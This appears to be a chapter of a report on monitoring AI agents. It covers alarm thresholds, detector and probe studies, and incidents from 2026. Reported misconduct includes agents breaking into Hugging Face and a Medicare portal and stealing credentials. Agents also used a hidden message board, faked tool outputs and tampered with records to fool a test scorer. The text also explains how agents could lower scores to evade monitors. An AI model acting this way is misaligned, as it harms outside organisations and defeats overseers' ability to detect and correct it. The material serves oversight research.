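An agent trying to evade a monitor can reword a command more easily than it can change a step that the attack requires, such as sending data out of the company. Rules about such steps catch more new attacks and are also harder to evade, but they match more legitimate work.

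### Random thresholds and random inspection

A team can also make the threshold unpredictable. Suppose g/c is 1 and the monitor randomly sets the threshold for each session at 3.09 or 2.09, with equal probability. Someone who lowers their score from just above 3.09 to just below it still has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm. The move is worth only half as much as before, so nobody will lower their score by more than 0.5. The random threshold catches about 79% of known attacks and raises 97 false alarms per 10,000 harmless sessions. A fixed threshold with the same number of false alarms, at about 2.34, would catch 75%.

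That is a modest gain, and it depends on the attacker not knowing which threshold applies. An attacker who can easily repeat the same attack will eventually get the higher threshold. Two sessions with identical scores may also be treated differently, which the team could find hard to justify after an incident.

Random inspection goes further and ignores the score. Reviewers read a random share q of all sessions in full, so lowering the score doesn't reduce the chance of an inspection. Suppose a violation brings a benefit b if nobody catches it and a loss L if somebody does, and an inspection recognises a violation with probability r. The chance of getting caught is qr, so the expected payoff from a violation is

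(1 − qr) × b − qr × L.

Inspection deters the violation when this is negative, which means

qr > b / (b + L).

If the company in the running example spent its whole alert budget on random inspection, its reviewers would read 100 of each day's 100,000 sessions, so q would be 0.1%. If they recognised 80% of violations, qr would be 0.08%, and the loss would have to be about 1,250 times the benefit to deter anyone. Prison and the loss of the money might be enough to deter a person from structuring a small deposit. The inspections themselves would catch very little, since with 10 bad sessions a day, the reviewers would come across one about every 100 days.

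An agent may have nothing to lose. It has no salary or savings, and it may remember nothing from one session to the next. The company can shut it down or retrain it, but that deters the agent only if it expects this to happen and prefers to avoid it. If L is zero, the condition becomes qr > 1, which is impossible, so no amount of inspection would deter the agent. Retraining after a violation can still change how later versions behave, but this corrects the behaviour rather than deterring it, and it carries the risk described above if the verdicts come from the same monitor.

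An agent that anticipates penalties might be deterred by inspection, though few developers would want to depend on that. Deterrence makes more sense for the people who use agents, since they can lose their accounts or jobs, or be prosecuted. Random inspection is useful even when it deters nobody, because it lets a team estimate how many bad sessions its monitor misses.

### Does adaptation matter if most failures happen without it?

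In most of the agent incidents that became public in 2026, nobody seems to have been trying to beat a monitor. A team might conclude from this that it should focus on new behaviour rather than on deliberate evasion.

The objection is right that monitors can fail without any adaptation, as in the second section's model of new behaviour. But adaptation alone is enough to make a monitor fail when adapting is easy. With g/c at 2, the threshold of 3.09 catches only 14% of the attacks the team tuned it on. Adaptation also makes new behaviour even harder to detect. With g/c at just 1, it lowers detection from 5.6% to about 0.5%.

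Public incidents are also a biased sample, since they include only what somebody noticed. Successful attempts to stay below a threshold would be the least likely to appear among them. Their absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that few occurred, though this doesn't show that many did.

For most teams, collecting examples of new behaviour is probably still the better first step, because it helps whether or not the watched party adapts. Avoiding training pressure to adapt takes much less effort, since the company decides whether to use the monitor's output in the reward.

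## Do monitors of AI agents hold up on tools and attacks they were not tuned on?

Giving agents a new tool changes their sessions, even if nobody is attacking. This can make a monitor less accurate in two ways. First, the tool may shift the scores. Suppose it adds 10 points to every suspicion score on a scale from 0 to 100. Attacks still score above harmless sessions, so AUROC stays the same, but a harmless session that would have scored 62 now scores 72 and raises an alarm at the threshold of 70. The team can fix this by moving the threshold to 80. Second, the monitor may be unable to distinguish attacks that use the new tool from harmless work that uses it. AUROC is then near 0.5, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

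Error rates at one fixed threshold can get worse in both cases, so a test that reports only those can't show which has happened.

### What eleven evaluations left out

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents' traces. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations had no test on a second benchmark, and the other five had only a partial one. Only one included attackers who adapt. The researchers found the eleven through targeted searches, so they may have missed others.

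They then ran the missing tests on their own detectors. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. The detectors score each session after it ends, so they can find a hijacked session but not prevent the hijacking.

The tests use two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic traces that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote for five domains: email, banking, web, coding and medicine. Each domain has its own tools, 103 in all. AgentDojo has recordings of agents working with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tools. Abbasi and colleagues took 392 harmless runs and 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded from these recordings. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift.

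Five of the detectors learned from labelled traces. The sixth, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt that Meta released for a general language model, and the researchers did not train it on either benchmark. The table gives each detector's AUROC on AgentDrift with familiar tools, on an AgentDrift domain whose tools were all missing from training, and on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift.

| Detector | What it uses | Familiar tools | New domain and tools | Other benchmark |
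|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Ten features, such as the length of the trace | 0.83 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.48 |
| Combined | Those features and how often the agent called each tool | 0.88 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.47 |
| Sequence | Those features and the order of the tool calls | 0.94 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.51 |
| Embedding | A numerical summary of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.48 |
| Word-count | The words in the trace | 0.999 | 0.98–0.996 | 0.52 |
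| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.86 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.93 |

The researchers set each trained detector's threshold so that 80% of the attacks in the training data scored at or above it, and they never adjusted it on test data. This threshold is therefore based directly on known attacks, whereas the method in the first section bases it on harmless sessions.

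### A good AUROC and mostly false alarms

With familiar tools, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of alarms would be real, by the precision formula in the third section, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At the company with 100,000 sessions a day, the detector would raise about 19,000 false alarms a day, while reviewers can read only 100.

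Precision depended as much on the kind of harmless session as on the attack rate. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company whose agents do a lot of security work should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

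The sequence detector did better, with a precision of 24%. Its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught only 68%, even though the new sessions came from the same benchmark.

### New tools

New tasks did little harm to the detectors' performance as long as the tools were familiar. To isolate the effect of the tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names at test time and changed nothing else. With every name hidden, the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.787 and the sequence detector's from 0.936 to 0.674. The behavioural detector ignores tool names and stayed at 0.830. The ranking of the three had reversed by the time about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. A team that chose a detector by its score on familiar tools would therefore have picked the sequence detector, which did worst on new ones.

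False alarms rose much more than AUROC fell. The combined detector's false-positive rate went from 19% to 66%, and the sequence detector's from 4.5% to 74%. Training on four domains and testing on the fifth had a similar effect. The combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%.

The reason is easiest to see in the combined detector, which computes

score = tool part + behaviour part + constant.

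In a session where every tool is unknown, all the tool counts are zero. The tool part of the score is then the same for every session, and in the five new domains it was between 1.65 and 1.90. The score is the logarithm of the odds of an attack, so the detector multiplied those odds by between 5 and 7, compared with an average training session, just because the tools were unknown. This pushed many harmless sessions over the threshold. The detector also got worse at ranking attacks above harmless sessions, because it had learned its behaviour weights in combination with tool counts that were now all zero.

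The sequence detector has a placeholder for unknown tools, but no training session contained an unknown tool, so training never gave the placeholder a useful value. Abbasi and colleagues fixed this with dropout, replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training. When every tool name was hidden, the retrained detector had an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.674 for the original. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names were hidden, and it did no worse on familiar tools.

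The embedding detector has no such gap, since it processes the name of a new tool like any other text. It still ranked attacks well in every new domain, but its threshold failed. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% in web. At the company with 100,000 sessions a day, false alarms would rise from about 100 a day to between 4,600 and 10,600. In banking and email, the share of attacks it caught fell instead, to 35% and 62%, so a team could not have predicted whether to raise or lower the threshold.

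### A new benchmark

The detectors trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level on AgentDojo. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same five designs reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on some AgentDojo tasks and tested on others, so AgentDojo's difficulty does not explain the failure.

The word-count detector gives the best clue to what went wrong. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appears in 74% of harmless traces and in under 5% of attacked ones, a difference with no obvious connection to hijacking. Removing all digits hardly changed the result, because many other words also predicted the label. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks appear in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run, so a rule that looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. But the same phrases also appear in 95% of the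 runs in which the attack failed. The rule is useful for detecting attempted attacks, but it can't tell whether the agent obeyed.

These are shortcuts of the kind Arp and colleagues found in malware data. They probably explain much of the failure, but the experiment can't prove it, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, methods of constructing attacks and definitions of a hijack. The behavioural features relied heavily on a property of tool outputs that attackers can influence, and detection on AgentDrift fell sharply when the researchers altered that property.

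### The monitor that transferred

AlignmentCheck asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. The model gets the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tool outputs, so it doesn't get the instructions planted in them. AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 as the model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Meta's released rule raises an alarm if the model flags any single action. The next table shows the rule's results on both benchmarks, with precision calculated for a 2% attack rate.

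| Benchmark | Underlying model | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

All four rows use the same prompt and rule. Replacing Llama with Claude more than tripled precision on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, so a team can't rely on a false-positive rate from somebody else's test. Even the best row would mean about 3,800 false alarms a day at the company in the running example. The 32% is imprecise, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because there are so few harmless AgentDojo runs.

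The ranking result may be somewhat inflated, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. The monitor also depends on informative tool names. When the researchers hid every name, its AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765 with Llama.

None of these numbers is a reliable forecast. AgentDrift is synthetic, and having no tools in common between domains is an extreme case. When the researchers held out parts of AgentDojo in a similar way, the behavioural detector did not consistently outperform the combined one. The AgentDojo recordings come from models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, and current agents may behave differently when hijacked. An attacker who adapted would presumably lower detection further, but the study did not test one.

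### Judging the text or judging the action

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also started from AgentDojo in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, but chose harmless sessions that remove the shortcut of matching attack phrases. All of their injection traces contain the planted instructions. The agent obeys them in 1,881 traces, and refuses them and finishes the user's task in 947. A list of attack phrases would match both groups, so it should score about 0.5.

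The benchmark has about 6,200 traces. Another part contains 582 traces in which a user splits a harmful request into steps that look harmless, and 583 harmless counterparts. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups, most of which score the trace from 1 to 10 as it unfolds.

Two of the set-ups give the same language model, Gemma 4, the whole conversation up to the current message. The intent monitor prompts it to assess the intent of the tasks taken together, and the action monitor prompts it to assess the agent's current action. On split requests, the AUROC was 0.96 for the intent monitor and 0.95 for the action monitor. On injections, it was 0.52 for the intent monitor and 0.985 for the action monitor. At a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the intent monitor missed 4% of split requests and the action monitor missed 6%. The action monitor missed 0.3% of injections at that limit,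 but the intent monitor could not meet the limit on injections at any threshold, since the lowest false-positive rate it could reach was 63%.

This agrees with the result for AlignmentCheck, which also judges actions. The difference between the two set-ups is fairly strong evidence that the question in the prompt matters, because nothing else important changed. The low miss rates are less reliable. A 10% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day at the company in the running example. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same harmless traces they used for the evaluation, and a single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool outputs.

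Refusals caused many false alarms. The researchers made versions of the split requests in which the agent refuses instead of taking the first harmful action. On most underlying models, the action monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these. The researchers counted these alarms as errors because the agent did no harm, although some teams would want to know about a user who makes such requests.

An alarm can also come at the wrong time. On split requests, the action monitor's first alarm came between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 43% of cases. Most of the other first alarms came too early, during preparatory work that a reviewer might reasonably have let continue.

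### Different monitors miss different misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench*, the collection of 3,010 paired cases from the first section, covers a wider range of misbehaviour, but mostly in single answers rather than agent sessions. It has 1,172 cases on safety violations (harmful answers and insecure code), 962 on sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer after a misleading hint, and 876 on specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how a task is scored. The table gives results for four monitors with a plain yes-or-no prompt. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

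| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

GPT-4o-mini missed half of the safety violations, which were the easiest category for the other three models. It missed 18% of the specification gaming cases, so a team that tested it only on those would underestimate how many safety violations it misses. All four models are inexpensive and older, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The false-positive rates are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because every harmless case involves the same request as a bad one.

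Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's misses from 36% to 18% across all categories but raised its false alarms from 32% to 48%. For this monitor, adding examples had much the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold.

A moved threshold may also explain part of the training result in the first section, where a monitor trained on insecure code missed 86% of scoring loopholes in coding tasks. Yang and colleagues repeated that experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B. The share of loopholes it missed rose from 43% to 90%, but its false alarm rate on the matching harmless cases fell from 47% to 1%, so it raised far fewer alarms of either kind. If its internal scores resembled the normal distributions in the second section's model, the scores for bad and harmless cases were at least as far apart as before, and a lower threshold could recover much of the loss. This is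 only a conjecture, because a monitor that answers yes or no has no threshold to lower.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. The smaller Qwen3-4B missed 49% of the coding loopholes before any training and 70% after training on the whole collection.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

Some agents write programs that run without them, along with checks meant to call the agent back when something goes wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether these checks detect failures that the agent had never seen. They changed the environment in ways that left the task achievable, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance.

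They compared the checks with a general monitor, a form of anomaly detection that learns the usual range of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when a run falls outside those ranges. The table shows results for programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Task | Failures missed by the program's own checks | Failures missed by the general monitor | Changed programs that still worked but set off the general monitor |
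|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 18% | 58% |
| Adjusting the capacity of a simulated service | 64% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld, daily reports from simulated apps | 89% | 61% | 40% |

In one Seaquest program, a check confirmed that picking up a diver increased the number of divers on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The program never picked one up again, so the check never ran, and the program's rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

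Changing how often a check had to fail before raising an alarm never made the checks usable. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics to the Seaquest checks did help, reducing misses to 4%. The general monitor already uses many statistics, but like other anomaly detectors it can't distinguish unusual behaviour from harmful behaviour. A simpler rule raised an alarm when the program's success count fell below half of normal. It missed 7% to 9% of failures in the first three tasks and flagged at most 11% of the programs that still worked. That rule can't be used in AppWorld, because the program can't determine whether its report is correct.

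Codex wrote much better checks when the instructions explained that only a failed check would call it back. Its miss rate fell from 69% to 6% on new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation still had miss rates of 84% to 100% in AppWorld.

Cao and colleagues studied changed environments, without attackers. The failures were also concentrated in a few changes, with 5 causing 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest. The comparison somewhat favours the general monitor, because it had normal runs to learn from and the programs' own checks did not.

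### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal numbers (activations) a language model produces as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not agent traces. However, the main difficulty was length, and agents also produce very long records.

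A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores, so a harmful request that takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt has only about 0.06% of the weight in the average.

One fix is to use the highest token score instead of the average, but this causes false alarms on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A 500-token prompt then raises a false alarm 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but one probe that used the highest score still flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, though it missed no long attacks.

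The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training another probe on long prompts cut its misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. Neither method helped with every kind of attack. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that an automated red team had rewritten. When language models acted as monitors, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a similarly small share of long and short attacks, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

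*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a deception probe that detects falsification in agent traces. The probe caught 57% of the bad traces when the threshold was set for a 2% false-positive rate, but only 19% when it was set for 1%. It ranks traces very well on average but poorly among the highest scores, where an alarm threshold has to be. The false-positive rates are per turn, so the chance of a false alarm during a long harmless session is higher.

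Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious inputs fail to generalise. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes poor generalisation to narrow training data, and found that probes trained on varied writing styles reached AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets when they use only a few directions in the model's activations. The researchers derived these directions by having the model play harmless and harmful characters.

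In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that one probe can catch every kind of deception. Their best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger gain requires knowing which kind of deception to expect, which a team facing new behaviour doesn't know. Kumar's result is encouraging about new styles, but it is weaker evidence that probes will catch new kinds of deception.

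### When a new threshold is enough

A team can reset a threshold without any examples of attacks. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, the company in the running example can score a day's traffic and set the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. The embedding detector on new tools and AlignmentCheck on a new benchmark are the best candidates for this, because both kept most of their ability to rank attacks above harmless sessions. But neither would be a good detector even with a new threshold. In the second section's model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 has a mean attack score of about 2.1 and would catch about 16% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

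The detectors that depended on particular tool names also became worse at ranking attacks above normal sessions, and a new threshold can't fix that. When Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, the combined detector's false-positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%, which is still far too high. The sequence detector would have caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

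Resetting the threshold can also hide the damage, because the number of alarms returns to 100 a day and the monitor appears to work again. If it ranks sessions no better than chance, those 100 alarms are a random sample of the day's traffic and will include about one in every thousand attacks. To rule this out, the team needs some bad sessions that use the new tool. About 30 would be enough to detect a complete loss of ranking ability, since the AUROC of a monitor that ranks at random would then have a standard error of about 0.05.

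If a monitor no longer ranks attacks above normal behaviour, the fix depends on the cause. When the monitor has never learned to handle unknown tools, hiding tool names during training can help a great deal and requires no new attacks. When it has learned the wording of one benchmark, more traces from that benchmark will only reinforce its reliance on that wording, so the team needs attacks from other sources or a monitor that scores actions instead of text. A signature list or a program's own checks may give a new failure no score at all, in which case someone has to add a new signal for them to check.

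## What did alarms catch and miss in the agent incidents of 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two alarms had gone off at OpenAI in the weeks before, and another went off six days afterwards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the date of each alarm and describes how staff responded.

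The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet. But they shared an internal store of software packages, Artifactory, and had learned to leave one another notes there. OpenAI calls these notes a "message board".

| Date | Signal | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
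| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to see which ones answer | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | A monitoring system raised an alert after heavy use by agents had knocked out Artifactory | Found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
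| 8–13 July | None recorded | |
| 19 July | The cybersecurity tool detected unusual calls concerning accounts and permissions | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

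The 19 July alarm therefore helped OpenAI discover its part in the attack, but by then the attack had been over for six days. OpenAI might have made the link through the stolen credentials even if Hugging Face had published nothing.

### Why the alarms didn't stop the attack

One reason was limited coverage, since an alarm threshold has no effect on sessions that aren't monitored. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding agents, like those in the first section, rather than on research workloads such as ExploitGym. The company had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

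OpenAI later ran sessions from the incident through one of its production safeguards, in which a second model reviews risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, the safeguard flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions too, although METR did not test this.

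The cybersecurity tool raised alerts in the research environment in June and on 19 July, so it was working there, but OpenAI records no alerts from it between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI doesn't say why. The tool may have lacked the necessary data, had no rule for what the agents were doing, or had a threshold that was too high. OpenAI has since installed more sensors on the machines that run agents, which suggests that missing data was at least part of the problem.

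The 27 June failure was different because the alarm worked. It went off two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but they judged that it wasn't serious enough to stop the run. A port sweep during a hacking test is a hard negative, like the activity of Uber's penetration testers in the third section. It was much less ordinary for agents in separate tests to exchange messages.

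OpenAI's earlier response process probably had no category for unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and it is now drafting a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which includes such coordination. OpenAI does not say outright that the earlier process left it out, but this seems the most natural reading.

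Finally, nobody connected the warnings. One team saw the message board in late May, and the 27 June responders found it again. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know in early July that the board existed or why the communication mattered. Staff treated the outage as a compromised service, repaired it and restarted the tests.

Suppose a company stops a run only when a single alert scores 70 or more, and three alerts about the same group of agents score 40, 50 and 60. Together, the three alerts are much stronger evidence than any one of them, but the run continues because the company judges each alert separately.

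Most outside accounts also put much of the blame on the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same diagnosis in its title. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It doesn't say how many alerts its responders were handling at the time, so alarm fatigue is possible but unproven.

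The incident is weak evidence that a numerical threshold was set wrongly, because OpenAI has published no suspicion scores for the period and the clearest failures are in coverage and triage. Still, the decision of 27 June resembles a badly tuned threshold in that the responders had an idea of what a serious incident looks like, presumably from earlier incidents, and this one didn't match it.

The speed of the response also mattered. The 19 July alert, the most successful alarm in this case, went off at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own cybersecurity monitoring tool. The alert came before much of that day's damage but did not prevent it.

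### What METR found

OpenAI gave two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

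The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They often wrote this plainly in their reasoning, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. This suggests that monitors that read reasoning could catch such attacks, at least when agents aren't trying to hide their aims. In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to tamper with their records were trying to deceive the scorer, not human reviewers.

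Some agents succeeded in altering the records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, METR found tool outputs that agents had faked, although all the examples it saw were small and obvious tests. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may concern different sets of logs. If tampering does reach the logs a monitor reads, the monitor will score the falsified version.

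METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search the transcripts. The search for faked outputs missed several cases, including some by the agent that had started the main message board, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for and didn't have to respond while the agents were running. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript, compared with a few cents per session for Uber's system. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and METR analysed them many times. A single reading would cost far less, but cost may still be more of an obstacle for agents that work for days than for the agents in the third section.

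METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's review would leave out how well the safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The review therefore confirms much about what the agents did but does not independently check the alarm record.

### Would OpenAI's current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The dates are consistent with this, since the agents started a new message board on the afternoon of 8 July, about two and a half days before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans.

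But OpenAI's claim is based on a known case. By the time it made the claim, its staff had studied the incident for weeks and had improved their retrospective searches for this kind of behaviour. If any of those improvements went into the monitor, the monitor was partly tuned on the attack it was supposed to detect. Replaying a past incident is a sensible check, but passing it is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one.

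This incident was also unusually easy to detect, because so many agents took part. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours. Suppose a monitor detects only 5% of bad sessions, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of 50 agents is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 bad sessions would still be expected to flag about 60 of the 1,200 agents, so it could have paged staff in time. If one agent had been acting alone, the same monitor would have had only a 5% chance of raising an alarm.

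The claim also comes without a false-alarm rate. According to METR, the experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had done nothing wrong, a false-positive rate of 1% would have produced 200 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% would have produced 20. A monitor that flagged every session would also have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, so without the false-alarm rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the detection is due to a good monitor and how much to a low threshold.

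And a page only helps if somebody acts on it. The alert of 27 June already gave OpenAI two weeks' warning.

### The new alert rules

OpenAI's new rules for responders may therefore matter more than its new monitor. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, a run continued unless somebody decided there was enough reason to stop it.

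Another 30-minute target covers how soon the monitor should notify staff after it finds something concerning. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June. The alert would first have had to count as severe. Responders would then have had to decide what "false positive" means, a term that Alahmadi and colleagues found to be ambiguous in security centres too. The port sweep was real, but a responder who saw it as a normal part of a hacking test could still have called it a false positive. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours to escalate should help, because it will include coordination between agents whatever their task.

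The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because an unresolved page interrupts an experiment as well as taking up several teams' time. If pages are frequent, staff will have a strong reason to ask for a higher threshold, which would make the alarm more likely to miss new behaviour, as the second section described.

By August, OpenAI had also extended its monitoring of reasoning to reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. This addresses the gap in coverage from July. The monitor examines sequences of actions as well as reasoning, and looks for deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards, among other things. The company is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them, and automatic tests that check whether its controls still work.

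### How other incidents came to light

Most of the other well-known cases from 2026 were discovered in a later search or by someone outside the team that ran the agent.

| Incident | Who or what found it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents posting on a German programming wiki, from May | The wiki's moderators, then outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI's later search of its records |
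| Anthropic models in the systems of three organisations, from April | Unclear |
| Meta agent outside its test environment, July or August | Unclear |
| Agents probing the website of Epoch AI, 20 October | Epoch AI, the target |
| Meta's Muse agent reading private messages, late 2026 | Meta employees |
| xAI's Grok Bot trying to open employees' accounts, late 2026 | The company whose employees used it |

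The Medicare case shows how long a quiet incident can go unnoticed. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 29 days later.

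That notice was an accurate alarm, but it sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that the agency's security team checked once a day. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The wiki case was much more visible. Researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) dates the first activity to May. Moderators began deleting the pages in June. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, so somebody at the company may have noticed before the story became public in September. It isn't known whether an alarm prompted those visits.

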